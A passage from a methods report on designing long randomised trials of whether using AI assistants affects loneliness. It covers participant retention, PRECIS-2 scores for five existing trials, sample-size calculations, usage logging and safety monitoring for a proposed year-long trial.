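Over a year, people change jobs, fall ill and move house. Randomisation spreads these events about evenly between the groups, but they still make the estimate of the assistant's effect less precise.

Changes to the product are harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's updates or moderation rules, so they couldn't tell whether the app had changed between surveys. A randomised trial that gave people an assistant for a year would still make a fair comparison, but it would measure the combined effect of every version released that year. More of the comparison group would probably also start using an assistant, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

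### Keeping people in the study

Losing 63% of participants would undermine a year-long trial, but there has been surprisingly little good research on how to prevent it. Cochrane's *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate*, a 2021 review, covered 81 experiments on retention, mostly about postal questionnaires in health trials. It made 52 comparisons and found high-certainty evidence for none of them. It found moderate support for combining payment with a reminder or advance notice. Asking people to keep a diary as well as answer the usual follow-up reduced retention, so trials that plan daily surveys may lose more participants.

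Paying participants raises response rates more than giving them gifts. *Designing and using incentives to support recruitment and retention in clinical trials* reports that money raised responses to electronic questionnaires by a factor of 1.25, which would raise a 60% response rate to 75%. Non-monetary rewards made no difference overall.

It is less clear whether paying participants more keeps them in a study. *A systematic review of the effect of retention methods* (Booker, Harding and Benzeval, 2011) found that larger incentives kept more people in population studies. But in *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, raising pay from £6 to £9 an hour had no significant effect. For people who already answer surveys for money, being paid at all may matter more than a modest raise.

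The same experiment varied the gap between its five sessions. With one-week gaps, 80% of people completed all five, compared with 50% with four-week gaps, and the researchers suggest keeping gaps short. But the weekly schedule lasted four weeks, compared with 16 for the other, and it lost people faster, at about 5.4% of those remaining per week compared with 4.2%. The result is no evidence that more frequent surveys would keep more people in a year-long study.

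Making participation easier looks more promising. Teague, Youssef and colleagues (2018), in *Retention strategies in longitudinal cohort studies*, compared 143 long-running studies, which kept an average of 73.5% of their participants. Studies that reduced the burden on participants, for example by letting them choose how to respond, kept 10% more of their sample. The total number of retention methods made no difference.

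Studies that used reminders lost 10% more participants, but researchers may send more reminders because people are already dropping out. *Participant retention practices in longitudinal clinical research studies with high retention rates* examined 19 studies that kept at least 80% of participants for a year or more, and found that reminders were among the most common methods. It had no comparison group of less successful studies, so it doesn't show that reminders work. Reminders are cheap, so a trial could randomise who gets them to test whether they improve retention.

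Short surveys burden participants less but give noisier measurements, as with the single question about isolation. One compromise is to ask a few questions often and give the full loneliness questionnaire only a few times a year.

Payment should depend on answering surveys, with the same amounts and dates in every group. In the Stanford trial, a bonus for abstaining gave one group more reason to stay in the trial than the other. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second. Paying more for later surveys seems sensible when the last one matters most.

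When people stop answering surveys, medical researchers can sometimes follow them through hospital records or death registers. No register records loneliness, but participants could agree at the start to share their assistant's usage history and perhaps their health records. If the people who dropped out had been using the assistant increasingly often, the researchers would know the remaining answers probably understated heavy use. Records of antidepressant prescriptions could show whether some of the people who dropped out had become seriously unwell.

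Researchers also need to keep surveying people who stop the assigned activity. SPIRIT, a guideline for writing trial protocols, calls for a plan to do this, but *Evaluating the use of SPIRIT on participant retention in randomised trials* found no trial that had completed every part of the guideline's item on retention. Participants who stop using the assistant may assume they have nothing left to report, so the invitation should tell them that they can stop using it and still take every survey and be paid for it.

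## How closely the trials resemble ordinary use

A trial could show little about everyday life, even if every participant stayed for a year, if the researchers decided when people chatted and what about. Clinical researchers judge how closely a trial matches ordinary practice with the PRECIS-2 tool, which rates nine parts of the trial's design on a scale from explanatory to pragmatic. PRECIS-2 was designed for trials of medical treatments, but most of its questions also apply to AI assistants.

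### From a 1967 paper to a scoring tool

Schneiderman, later chief statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, wrote in 1966 about the idea that trials serve two purposes. His division of trials into early and late ones led to the three phases of drug testing, according to *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*. In 1967, Schwartz and Lellouch coined the terms "explanatory" and "pragmatic" in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts that they opened the paper by complaining that most trials of treatments were badly formulated from the start.

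They argued that researchers running an explanatory trial define the treatment strictly and pick people to suit it, while those running a pragmatic trial start with the people the result will apply to and define the treatment loosely enough to suit them. An explanatory trial of an assistant might start with an exact degree of warmth and recruit anyone willing to talk to it. A pragmatic trial might start with a university's next intake of students.

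Schwartz and Lellouch also suspected that researchers who want to inform a practical decision often end up with an explanatory trial by default. A group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed the original PRECIS between 2005 and 2008 to catch this mismatch, but it had no scoring system. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) describes the revised version, which more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers helped develop. A team first decides which kind of answer it wants, then scores each part of the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), with 3 meaning equally explanatory and pragmatic. It changes whatever doesn't fit its aim, so a low score isn't a fault if the team wants an explanatory trial.

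In *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) adapted the tool for trials aimed at healthcare providers instead of patients.

### The nine domains, translated

*An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, which covers a community programme to help women stop smoking, sorts the nine domains into three groups. Eligibility, recruitment and setting describe the people and the place. Organisation and the two kinds of flexibility describe the intervention, and the remaining three describe the data. The table adapts each domain to AI assistants.

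| Domain | Question for a trial of an assistant | What would score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Are participants like the people who use the assistant? | Anyone who uses it or might |
| Recruitment | How much effort and money did it take to attract them? | An unpaid invitation inside the app |
| Setting | Do they use their own account and device? | Both are their own |
| Organisation | Does the study supply a model, software or staff that users wouldn't normally have? | The product as sold |
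| Flexibility of delivery | Who chooses the topics, the mode and the assistant's manner? | The user |
| Flexibility of adherence | Does anyone make people chat, or stop them? | No quotas, checks or pay for use |
| Follow-up | How often do researchers contact people? | One survey at the end |
| Primary outcome | Would users care about the main result? | Loneliness or time with friends, over a long period |
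| Primary analysis | Does it include people who ignored their assignment? | Everyone, as assigned |

Encouragement that people would get anyway, such as an app's own notifications, doesn't lower the adherence score. A daily email from a researcher can, because it isn't part of ordinary use.

### Scores for five trials

The scores below rate how closely each trial resembles ordinary use of the kind of product it studied. They are this report's own judgement, and another rater could reasonably set many of them a point higher or lower.

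| Domain | MIT and OpenAI | Oxford and AI Security Institute | Replika and word games | Flourish | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Recruitment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Setting | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Organisation | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Flexibility of delivery | 1 (set topics), 3 (open-ended) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 (two-week group), 5 (one-day group) |
| Flexibility of adherence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 (two-week group), 5 (one-day group) |
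| Follow-up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Primary outcome | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Primary analysis | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The Stanford trial is the hardest to score because its groups differ so much. Loudon and colleagues advise scoring groups separately in such cases. The two-week group had a browser extension blocking AI websites and $80 at stake, which is a clear 1 for adherence. The one-day group went back to using its own accounts for its own purposes after a day, which is close to a 5.

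Which score matters depends on the question. Someone who wonders whether to give up ChatGPT would have to do it without the money or the extension, and might well lapse. Even in the one-day group, 20 of the 237 people who finished the trial failed to complete their day without AI. But if the question is what ordinary use does to people, the use that the researchers took away must be realistic, and by that standard the Stanford trial comes closer to ordinary use than the other four. It scores only 2 for eligibility because Zhao and colleagues needed people who used Chrome and would accept $40 a week to stop, and only 16% of the 7,900 people they screened met all the conditions.

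In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants downloaded the real ChatGPT app but signed in with an account the study provided. They may also have kept using their own accounts, which the researchers couldn't see, so the setting gets a 3. The open-ended groups could talk about anything, but only in their assigned mode.

That trial scores a 2 for analysis because of its exclusion rules. The researchers removed data from people who skipped the task three days in a row, averaged fewer than 10 messages a session, returned a main survey more than 72 hours late or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Some of the 1,558 people missing from the results may therefore not have quit. Loudon and colleagues gave a 2 to a cholesterol trial that dropped people who hadn't taken their tablets, which seems comparable.

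The Oxford trial's score of 4 for eligibility is generous. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the UK adult population, which suits a question about general-purpose assistants. But only 8% of participants had been using AI weekly for company or emotional support, and 4% daily. The trial would score 2 if it were judged against the people who confide in an AI. Its score of 1 for organisation is easier to defend, because nobody outside the study could have used the steered Llama.

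For the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano recruited people on Prolific whose previous work researchers had approved at least 95% of the time. They are probably more diligent than the average Replika user, and most of them weren't looking for a companion. The trial measured loneliness, but only one of its seven registered hypotheses compared the two groups directly, and it concerned whether people would keep up their activity afterwards. Most of the others concerned how humanlike the chatbot seemed, which matters more to psychologists than to users.

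The Flourish trial scores well partly because it is compared with a college that gives its students a wellbeing app. As a trial of ChatGPT, it would score much lower on eligibility and organisation. Its 3 for adherence is a compromise, because Cachia and colleagues asked students to open the app twice a week, but nobody lost course credit for ignoring it.

PRECIS-2 also leaves out some things that matter a great deal here. It only rates how well a result applies elsewhere, so the Stanford trial loses no points for its uneven dropout, and Flourish loses none for having the app's developers among its authors. PRECIS-2 has no domain for the comparator, on the assumption that one group carries on as usual. A trial that gave everyone ChatGPT and compared two voices could score 5 in every domain without showing whether ChatGPT makes people lonely.

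### Which limits money could remove

Recruitment and follow-up are low in almost all the trials, and adherence is low in those where researchers assigned people to chat every day or to stop. No assignment in the five trials lasted longer than six weeks.

How researchers recruit participants depends mostly on cost and access. Paid panels are quick, and their members are used to answering surveys. Inviting a random sample of ChatGPT users would be more realistic, but only OpenAI can easily do that.

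Long trials are expensive mainly because researchers pay participants to use the assistant as required. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 for 28 days of chatting and surveys. At that rate, a year would cost about $1,300 per person, or nearly $1.3 million for 981 people. People who use an assistant as they like need payment only for answering surveys, and Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 for a full set. This more realistic design is therefore cheaper per person, although it usually needs many more people.

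Some trials score low because their research questions require departures from ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people tire of a warm AI, so they needed frequent ratings and couldn't let participants stop when they got bored. Researchers who want to compare personal with impersonal topics have to assign the topics. If Zhao and colleagues had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants would presumably have switched to Gemini.

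The five-minute quota in the MIT and OpenAI trial is harder to justify in this way. The researchers could have assigned people to voice or text and let them chat as much or as little as they wanted. The groups would then have differed in how much they chatted as well as in whether they used voice or text, but that happened even with the quota.

Follow-up falls somewhere in between. Daily surveys suit a study of mood, but a few questionnaires could be enough for a trial of loneliness. Loudon and colleagues count a single survey at the end as pragmatic because it is unlikely to change how people behave, but asking someone every evening how many people they met that day might change their behavior.

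### The case for control

Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a warmer assistant, and after six months they are lonelier than the other half. The warmth itself may have caused this, or people may have talked to the warm version for longer or started discussing their break-ups with it instead of their work. An executive deciding whether to release the warm version may not care which, but an engineer who wants to keep the warmth and remove the harm needs to know, and a trial that lets people use the assistant freely can't show this. Kirk and colleagues kept sessions short and assigned the type of topic, so the groups differed in little besides the AI's manner and the sycophancy that came with it.

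Control also keeps the groups' experiences clearly different. In the Oxford trial, 78.6% of participants completed every session. If they had been free to ignore the AI, many would have, and the same number of people would have provided less evidence about warmth. Treweek and Zwarenstein note that explanatory trials often exclude people who adhere poorly or whose other conditions might dilute the effect. These exclusions make sense when the aim is to find out whether an effect exists at all.

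Controlled conditions also protect participants. Every conversation in the Oxford trial had a button for ending the session and alerting the researchers, although participants only pressed it for technical problems. The MIT and OpenAI team watched for extreme use and gave out details of mental health support with every survey. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers assign lonely people two hours a night with a companion chatbot. Five or ten minutes a day is much easier to defend, especially when nobody yet knows how large the harms might be.

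These arguments justify starting with controlled trials. In drug research, a treatment that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better in ordinary clinics, so a controlled trial can make a larger one unnecessary.

That reasoning applies less well to the existing trials of assistants. Loudon and colleagues describe a highly explanatory trial as one that gives the treatment its best chance to show an effect. A trial designed to detect harm from chatbots would therefore involve heavy use, by people likely to be susceptible, for long enough for harm to appear. The Oxford trial assigned a cross-section of the public 5 to 10 minutes of use a day, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five. Many people choose to use assistants for longer than that. These trials therefore have the artificial conditions of an explanatory trial without the heavy use, which makes their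 null results less reassuring.

The safeguards may weaken the treatment further. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week, which ordinary users don't get. Providing this material would be right even if it made harm harder to detect.

### What forced use can get wrong

The argument for realistic trials is that an assistant's effect depends partly on whether people choose to use it. People who seek out an assistant for company differ from people who talk to one because a study pays them, and the average over everyone can mislead about whether the assistant helps or harms.

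Take an invented population in which 10% of people would choose to confide in a chatbot every night, and doing so makes them 0.2 SD lonelier. The other 90% would never bother. If a study pays them to do it, they find it mildly pleasant and become 0.05 SD less lonely. A trial that makes everyone chat finds an average effect of

0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.025 SD

so the chatbot seems to reduce loneliness slightly. In ordinary life only the 10% chat, and the average effect of making the chatbot available is 0.1 × 0.2, or +0.02 SD. Here the forced trial has the direction wrong for anyone deciding whether to offer the chatbot. It could be perfectly well run, with no dropout and a huge sample, and the answer would still be wrong for that decision.

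A controlled trial could find this out by recruiting only people who want to confide in a chatbot, or by analysing them separately. But the researchers would have to identify these people in advance, and people aren't always good at predicting how they will use a new app.

### How realism shrinks the difference

The trouble is that an effect of 0.02 SD is extremely hard to detect. In a realistic trial, some people with access to an assistant won't use it, and some of the comparison group will use one anyway. If *u* is the share of regular users in the assistant group and *c* is the share in the comparison group, the difference between the groups is roughly

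effect of regular use × (*u* − *c*)

assuming that the effect is the same for everyone and that access changes nothing for people who don't use it. The number of people needed grows with the square of the shrinkage, so halving the difference in use quadruples the sample. The table assumes that regular use makes people 0.10 SD lonelier and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting this.

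| Regular users with access | Regular users in comparison group | Difference in loneliness | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.08 SD | 2,450 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.04 SD | 9,800 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.02 SD | 39,200 |

Adjusting for starting loneliness would reduce all four figures by the same proportion. A more realistic trial costs less per person but can easily cost more overall. Surveys for the last trial would cost about $1.7 million at $22.25 a person, while the first trial would cost about $314,000 even if it paid everyone $100, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did.

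The last row may be optimistic for a trial that offers free accounts to the general public, since anyone who wants an assistant can already get one.

Dividing the result by the difference in use, as in the Stanford trial's complier effect, would recover the 0.10 SD but not the lost precision. It would also change the question from the effect of being given an account to the effect of using one. *Attitudes in clinical trials* (Armitage, 1998) associates the pragmatic approach with intention-to-treat analysis and treats adjustment for non-compliance as an explanatory aim. A university deciding whether to buy accounts for its students needs the diluted figure, since some of its students will ignore them too, while a student deciding whether to use an account needs something closer to the undiluted one.

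A small difference in assistant use between the groups also makes a null result ambiguous. If both groups end up equally lonely, assistants may have no effect, or the comparison group may have been using ChatGPT all along. Records of use can distinguish these explanations only if they cover accounts that the study didn't provide. Encouraging one group to use an assistant more would increase the difference in use but make the trial somewhat less realistic.

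The Stanford trial avoided much of this by taking ChatGPT away from people who used it every day. About 81% of those who finished the trial in the two-week group abstained throughout, which places it near the second row of the table.

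## A design for a year-long trial

The main strength of the Stanford trial was that its participants already used an assistant every day, and a longer trial could recruit similar people. In the protocol below, researchers give a random half of the participants a reason to cut down for a year and do not otherwise intervene, to test whether established users become less lonely if they use AI assistants less. The protocol is a proposal based on the trials so far, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

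### The offer

Researchers would recruit adults who use an assistant at least five days a week and would consider cutting down for money. Everyone could go on using assistants as much as they liked, but researchers would offer a random half $10 for each week in which they used assistants on no more than two days. People could turn the offer down, or cut down for a while and then stop. Everyone would fill in the same surveys for the same pay, whether or not they cut down.

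This is an encouragement design, in which researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of participants to do something but let everyone decide whether to do it. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) ran a short version, encouraging some people in the UK to use ChatGPT for a set of tasks and discouraging others.

The main alternative is a complete break, as in the Stanford trial. That would make the groups differ more, but few people would go a year without AI for any sum a university could afford. With a limit of two days a week, a freelance programmer could save the jobs that need an assistant for those days. The offer of payment would still score badly for adherence on PRECIS-2, because people don't ordinarily earn money by avoiding ChatGPT, but the comparison group's use would be close to ordinary.

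Researchers could instead offer a free subscription to people who rarely use an assistant, to test the effect of starting to use one regularly. But the subscription might not change their use much. New England Public Media (2026) reports that free users of ChatGPT can send ten messages every five hours before they drop to a weaker model, while a $20 monthly subscription allows up to 1,280 a day. Someone who asks three questions a day would gain little from the higher limit.

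Interest in a free product can also fade quickly. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports the closest precedent for a long trial of this kind. Half of its 1,964 participants, all distressed Mexican women, got free access to an AI mental health app, and the trial followed everyone for six months. Among the women with access, use fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in week 8 and about 10% in week 26. A subscription offer makes more sense where assistants are hard to get, for example in a company that has so far blocked them.

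### How a gift can distort the result

As in the Stanford trial, researchers can divide the difference in loneliness by the difference in uptake to get the complier effect, which here is the effect on people who cut down because of the offer. This again requires some assumptions.

The offer has to change how much people use assistants, which researchers can confirm from usage records. It mustn't lead anyone to use them more, as it might if a participant reacted against it. One person's offer also mustn't affect another participant. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* lists this assumption first. Two flatmates in different groups could violate it, because the one who cuts down may spend more evenings talking to the other. Researchers should therefore enrol only one person per household.

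The hardest condition to meet is that the offer affects loneliness only by changing AI use. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* splits the effect of an offer into two parts:

effect of offer = *k* × effect on people who respond + (1 − *k*) × effect on everyone else

where *k* is the share of people who respond. Dividing by *k* gives the right answer only if the offer does nothing to everyone else, and if it affects those who respond only through their use of AI.

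A free subscription could easily fail this test. Suppose it turns 60% of recipients into regular users, and regular use makes them 0.10 SD lonelier. Suppose also that the pleasure of getting a gift makes every recipient 0.02 SD less lonely. The groups then differ by 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04 SD, and dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated effect of 0.07 SD instead of the true 0.10.

Paying people to cut down creates an error in the other direction. If cutting down reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD and the payment reduces it by another 0.02 SD among those who earn it, perhaps because they spend it on coffee with a friend, the estimate will be 0.12 SD.

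The comparison group should therefore get money too. Each week, researchers would pay everyone in it the average amount the offer group had earned. If 65% of the offer group earned their $10, each person in the comparison group would get $6.50. Both groups would then have the same extra income on average, so the money should affect them roughly equally. In a subscription trial, the comparison group could get a $20 voucher each month.

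Even with equal payments, an incentive to avoid AI could affect people's social lives in ways other than by changing their AI use. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on whether voting becomes a habit, which used social pressure to get people to vote in a 2006 primary. Some people may have voted in the later election because they remembered the pressure, even if they had skipped the primary. A weekly payment for avoiding AI might similarly prompt someone to ring a friend, even in a week when they used ChatGPT every day.

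Researchers can work out in advance how much this would matter. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, faced the same problem in a trial of text messages for people with diabetes, because the messages might help even those who never replied. Their method lets the effect on people who don't respond be a fraction γ of the effect on people who respond fully:

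effect on people who respond = effect of offer / (γ + (1 − γ) × *k*)

With an offer effect of 0.06 SD and *k* at 0.6, the estimate is 0.10 SD if γ is 0, 0.075 SD if γ is 0.5, and 0.06 SD if γ is 1. For any γ above 0, the estimate also includes any effects the offer has other than by changing AI use. The method assumes that both groups of people are affected in the same direction, so it wouldn't cover a case where the subscription pleases people but makes those who use it lonelier.

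### How many people to enrol

The number of people to enrol in each group is

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / ((*d* × *k*)² × (1 − *a*))

where *d* is the effect of cutting down in SDs, *k* the difference in uptake, *r* the correlation between starting and final loneliness, and *a* the share of people who drop out. The 15.7 is about twice the square of the 2.8 in the earlier formula for the smallest detectable effect, so it again gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

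Suppose *d* is 0.10 SD, as in the Stanford trial, and that after a year 90% of the comparison group and 30% of the offer group still use assistants on three or more days a week. Uptake then differs by 60 percentage points, so the expected difference in loneliness is 0.10 × 0.6, or 0.06 SD.

Without adjustment for starting scores or dropout, the trial needs 15.7 / 0.06², or about 4,360 people per group. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for starting scores multiplies this by 1 − 0.49, reducing it to about 2,220. If 30% of people drop out, researchers have to enrol 2,220 / 0.7, or about 3,180 per group and 6,360 in all.

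The correlation is a reasonable guess. Scores on the full loneliness scale correlated at 0.73 over a year in Russell's study, and among people who kept using chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found that a one-SD difference in wellbeing at the start predicted a 0.73 SD difference a year later. If the correlation were only 0.6, the trial would need about 3,990 people per group. The assumed dropout rate is more optimistic, because the year-long surveys of chatbot users lost more than half of their participants. But Angelucci and colleagues kept 82% of theirs for six months, partly by asking women to sign a pledge to take part before randomisation.

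Uptake is the biggest unknown. If it differs between the groups by 40 percentage points, the trial would need about 7,150 people per group, and if it differs by 20 points, about 28,600. In the Stanford trial 81% of finishers abstained fully, but only for two weeks and at $40 a week, so nobody knows whether $10 would keep people complying for a year. Cutting down to two days may also have a smaller effect than a complete break, though a year gives the effect longer to build up. Researchers should first run a three-month pilot with several payment levels, and go ahead only if they can afford the sample size its results imply.

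A trial of 6,360 people is large but feasible. The 28-day trial of personal AI conversations that Fortune described had 12,365 participants. Its *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) allowed for 10,000 people and 20% dropout, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 SD without adjusting for starting scores. A year-long trial would cost more. If people in the offer group earned their $10 in two weeks out of three, each would receive about $350. With matching payments to the comparison group, the total would be about $2.2 million before any survey fees.

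Enrolling extra people makes up for the precision lost to dropout but doesn't remove the bias it causes, so keeping people in the study matters as much as the sample size.

### Measuring use

Researchers need usage records because people's own reports can mislead. Two weeks after the break in the Stanford trial, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time with AI than the one-day group. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in time or messages. The records may have been too few to show a real difference, or people may have overstated how much they had changed.

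Participants would connect their main assistant accounts to the study and install software that logs when they open other assistants. The records should cover days of use, messages and sessions. Each month, participants would also list any assistants they used that the software can't detect, such as one on a work computer. People who refuse to share records should still be able to join, because the main result requires only their surveys.

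Payment gives people in the offer group a reason to hide their use. After the last payment, researchers could promise not to take any money back and then ask everyone about use that the records missed.

The records should also show what people use assistants for. A language model could sort each conversation into a few categories, such as work, practical help, emotional support and roleplay, much as OpenAI did in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*. The sorting program could run on the participant's own computer and send the researchers only the totals. Some participants would have to let a person check a sample of their conversations to estimate how often the program was wrong. The main alternative is to collect no information about conversations, as Fréget and colleagues did. This protects privacy better, but researchers then can't distinguish an hour spent on a tax return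 from an hour spent on a break-up.

Minutes of chat are a poor measure of use for AI agents that act without being asked. A woman might chat for five minutes a week while her agent answers 40 messages from friends and declines two invitations. Another person's agent might work on a spreadsheet all night without affecting anyone's social life. Researchers should count the tasks an agent completes, how many of them it started by itself, and how many messages it sent to other people. The offer also needs a rule for agents. The simplest rule is to count any day when an agent does anything for the participant as a day of use, so people would have to switch their agents off on the other days.

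### Analysing dose

Participants still choose how far to cut down, so comparing those who cut down a lot with those who cut down a little would repeat the weakness of the MIT and OpenAI trial. The dose analysis should instead compare the groups as assigned. Suppose the comparison group uses assistants on six days a week on average and the offer group on three, and the offer group is 0.06 SD less lonely. Dividing 0.06 by the three-day difference gives an increase in loneliness of 0.02 SD for each extra day of use per week. This assumes that each extra day has the same effect and, again, that the offer affects loneliness only by changing use.

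Spieker and colleagues point out that splitting a continuous dose in two, such as by counting people as either having cut down or not, tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose that, in the offer group, 40% of people go down to one and a half days a week and the other 60% go down to four, for an average of three. If only the 40% count as having cut down, researchers would divide 0.06 by 0.4 and report an effect of 0.15 SD. The real effect on those people is four and a half days at 0.02 SD each, or 0.09 SD. The rest of the reported effect comes from people who cut down too little to be counted.

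A single offer can't separate the effects of different kinds of use. Suppose it reduces practical use by two hours a week and personal conversations by half an hour, and loneliness falls by 0.06 SD. If *x* is the effect of an hour of practical use and *y* the effect of an hour of personal conversation, then

2*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.06

and any number of pairs would fit. A third group could get a different offer, which pays them to cut down only on personal conversations. If that reduces personal conversations by an hour and practical use by half an hour, and loneliness falls by 0.05 SD, then

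0.5*x* + *y* = 0.05

Both equations now hold only if *x* is 0.02 SD and *y* is 0.04 SD. This addition would be valuable, but it would need at least 3,180 more people, and the separate estimates would be less precise than the overall one.

### When to measure, and whom to ask

| Time | What researchers collect |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Full loneliness scale, depression questionnaire, two weeks of usage records, a week of daily social contacts, a friend's or relative's report |
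| Months 1, 3 and 9 | Three-question loneliness scale, depression questionnaire, meals eaten alone, assistants used |
| Month 6 | Full loneliness scale, depression questionnaire, a week of daily social contacts |
| Month 12 | Everything collected before assignment |
| Month 15, three months after the offer ends | Full loneliness scale, depression questionnaire, a friend's or relative's report |

Usage records would run continuously from the start to month 15. The main result is the full loneliness scale at month 12.

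The trial includes a measurement at month 15 because an effect may outlast the change in use. Angelucci and colleagues found that the app's benefits lasted for six months, although most women had stopped using it long before. At three months they randomly extended full access for some women, who used the app 39% more than the others but did not benefit further. If people in the AI assistant trial are still less lonely at month 15, usage records will show whether they are still using less AI.

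More frequent surveys would show changes in more detail, but they could lead to uneven dropout between the groups. Angelucci and colleagues sent a weekly WhatsApp message asking the women to choose a happy, neutral or sad emoji. About 78% replied on average, but dropout from these messages was nine percentage points higher among women with the app than among women without it. Dropout from the main surveys didn't differ between the groups.

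Questions about what people did are a useful check on questions about how they feel. Fréget and colleagues asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past week, and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. People can still misremember, but it is harder to distort an answer about last Tuesday's dinner than one about companionship. Volunteers could also let the researchers collect the number and length of their phone calls, without recording what anyone said.

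Each participant would also name a friend or relative willing to answer a few questions about how often the two had met or talked, how lonely the participant seemed, and how often the participant had asked for advice or help. The last question would test the Stanford team's explanation that assistants replace small requests to other people. The friend or relative may know about the offer and may see only part of the participant's life, so these reports can support the main result but can't replace it.

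### Handling events during the year

Over 12 months, companies will replace their models, and some participants will switch assistants or start therapy. The regulators' guideline ICH E9(R1) calls these intercurrent events, which affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist. Researchers should decide how to handle each one before the trial starts.

The guideline, which the US Food and Drug Administration also publishes, describes five strategies. For example, a man in the offer group might start therapy in month five. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use his month-12 score unchanged. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what he would have scored without therapy. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for instance by counting therapy as a bad result whatever his score. A while-on-treatment strategy uses only his scores up to month five.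 A principal-stratum strategy limits the question to people who wouldn't start therapy whichever group they were in, although nobody can tell exactly who they are.

The treatment-policy strategy suits nearly all intercurrent events in this trial. The estimand is then the difference in average loneliness at month 12 between frequent users who get the offer and frequent users who get the same money without conditions, whatever else happens to them during the year.

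| Event | How the main analysis handles it |
|---|---|
| A company replaces or changes a model | Treatment policy. Use all scores, and record the date and version. |
| A participant switches to another assistant | Treatment policy. The offer covers all assistants, so switching doesn't earn any money. |
| A participant ignores the offer or gives up on it | Treatment policy. The complier effect is a separate analysis. |
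| A participant starts therapy or medication | Treatment policy. Report how many did so in each group. |
| A participant dies | While alive. Use the last score, and report deaths by group. |
| A participant stops answering surveys | Not an intercurrent event. Treat the scores as missing. |

Starting therapy is the hardest case because AI may affect whether people do it. In the Mexican trial, access to the app made women 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the past month. If using an assistant less changes how many people see a therapist, that change is part of the effect of cutting down, and a hypothetical strategy would remove it. That strategy could still provide a useful second analysis for someone who has no access to therapy.

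Dropping everyone who starts therapy would be the worst option. The FDA's edition of the guideline warns that people who experience an event under one treatment often differ from those who experience it under the other. Those who start therapy in the offer group might be people who miss talking to the chatbot, while those who start it in the comparison group might be people whom the chatbot advised to get help. Researchers can't use the random offer to estimate the effect of therapy itself either, because the offer also changes AI use. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) points out that whether the exclusion restriction holds depends on which event researchers want to account for.

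A new model reaches both groups on the same day, so the comparison stays fair, although the result describes a mixture of versions. Researchers can learn a little more by spreading recruitment over six months. If a much warmer version comes out, some participants will get it in month two and others in month eight. Researchers could then check whether the difference between the groups at month three was larger among people who already had the new version. These people would also have reached month three at a different time of year, so the result would only be a clue.

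The main alternative is to give every participant the same version of the model for the whole year. This would make the result easier to interpret, but by December participants would be left with a version that other people no longer used.

ICH insists that trials distinguish leaving the study from giving up on the offer. If a participant goes back to using ChatGPT every day, their final score still counts, but if they stop answering questions, researchers have to make assumptions about that score. The plan should state those assumptions and include trimming bounds.

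### Safety and consent

Cutting down on assistant use could hurt some people, particularly those who talk to an assistant at night when nobody else is awake. The trial should exclude people in an acute crisis, and the published results should include the number excluded. It shouldn't exclude everyone who is lonely or depressed, because their results matter most.

Every survey would include the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale scored from 0 to 24 that Angelucci and colleagues also used. If someone scores 20 or more, a clinician should contact them within one working day. If the clinician advises them to stop cutting down, the study should keep paying them the $10 so that they have no financial reason to ignore the advice. They would stay in the trial and answer the remaining surveys.

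If the study software sends only totals, researchers won't know when a participant tells an assistant something alarming. The consent form has to make this clear, so that nobody believes a researcher is watching over them. Software that searched conversations for signs of distress might catch more emergencies, but it would require clinicians on call and would probably put off the people with the most private conversations.

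An independent committee should compare the groups at months 3, 6 and 9 for severe depression, psychiatric admissions and deaths. It could pause the offer if a difference had a *p*-value below 0.001. The threshold is strict because repeated checks would otherwise produce false alarms, but the committee should be free to act sooner on individual cases. A small early improvement in loneliness wouldn't be a reason to stop, since the trial is meant to measure effects over a year.

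With about 2,220 people finishing in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise in severe depression from 5% to about 7%. Detecting rarer harms would still require the much larger samples in company data.

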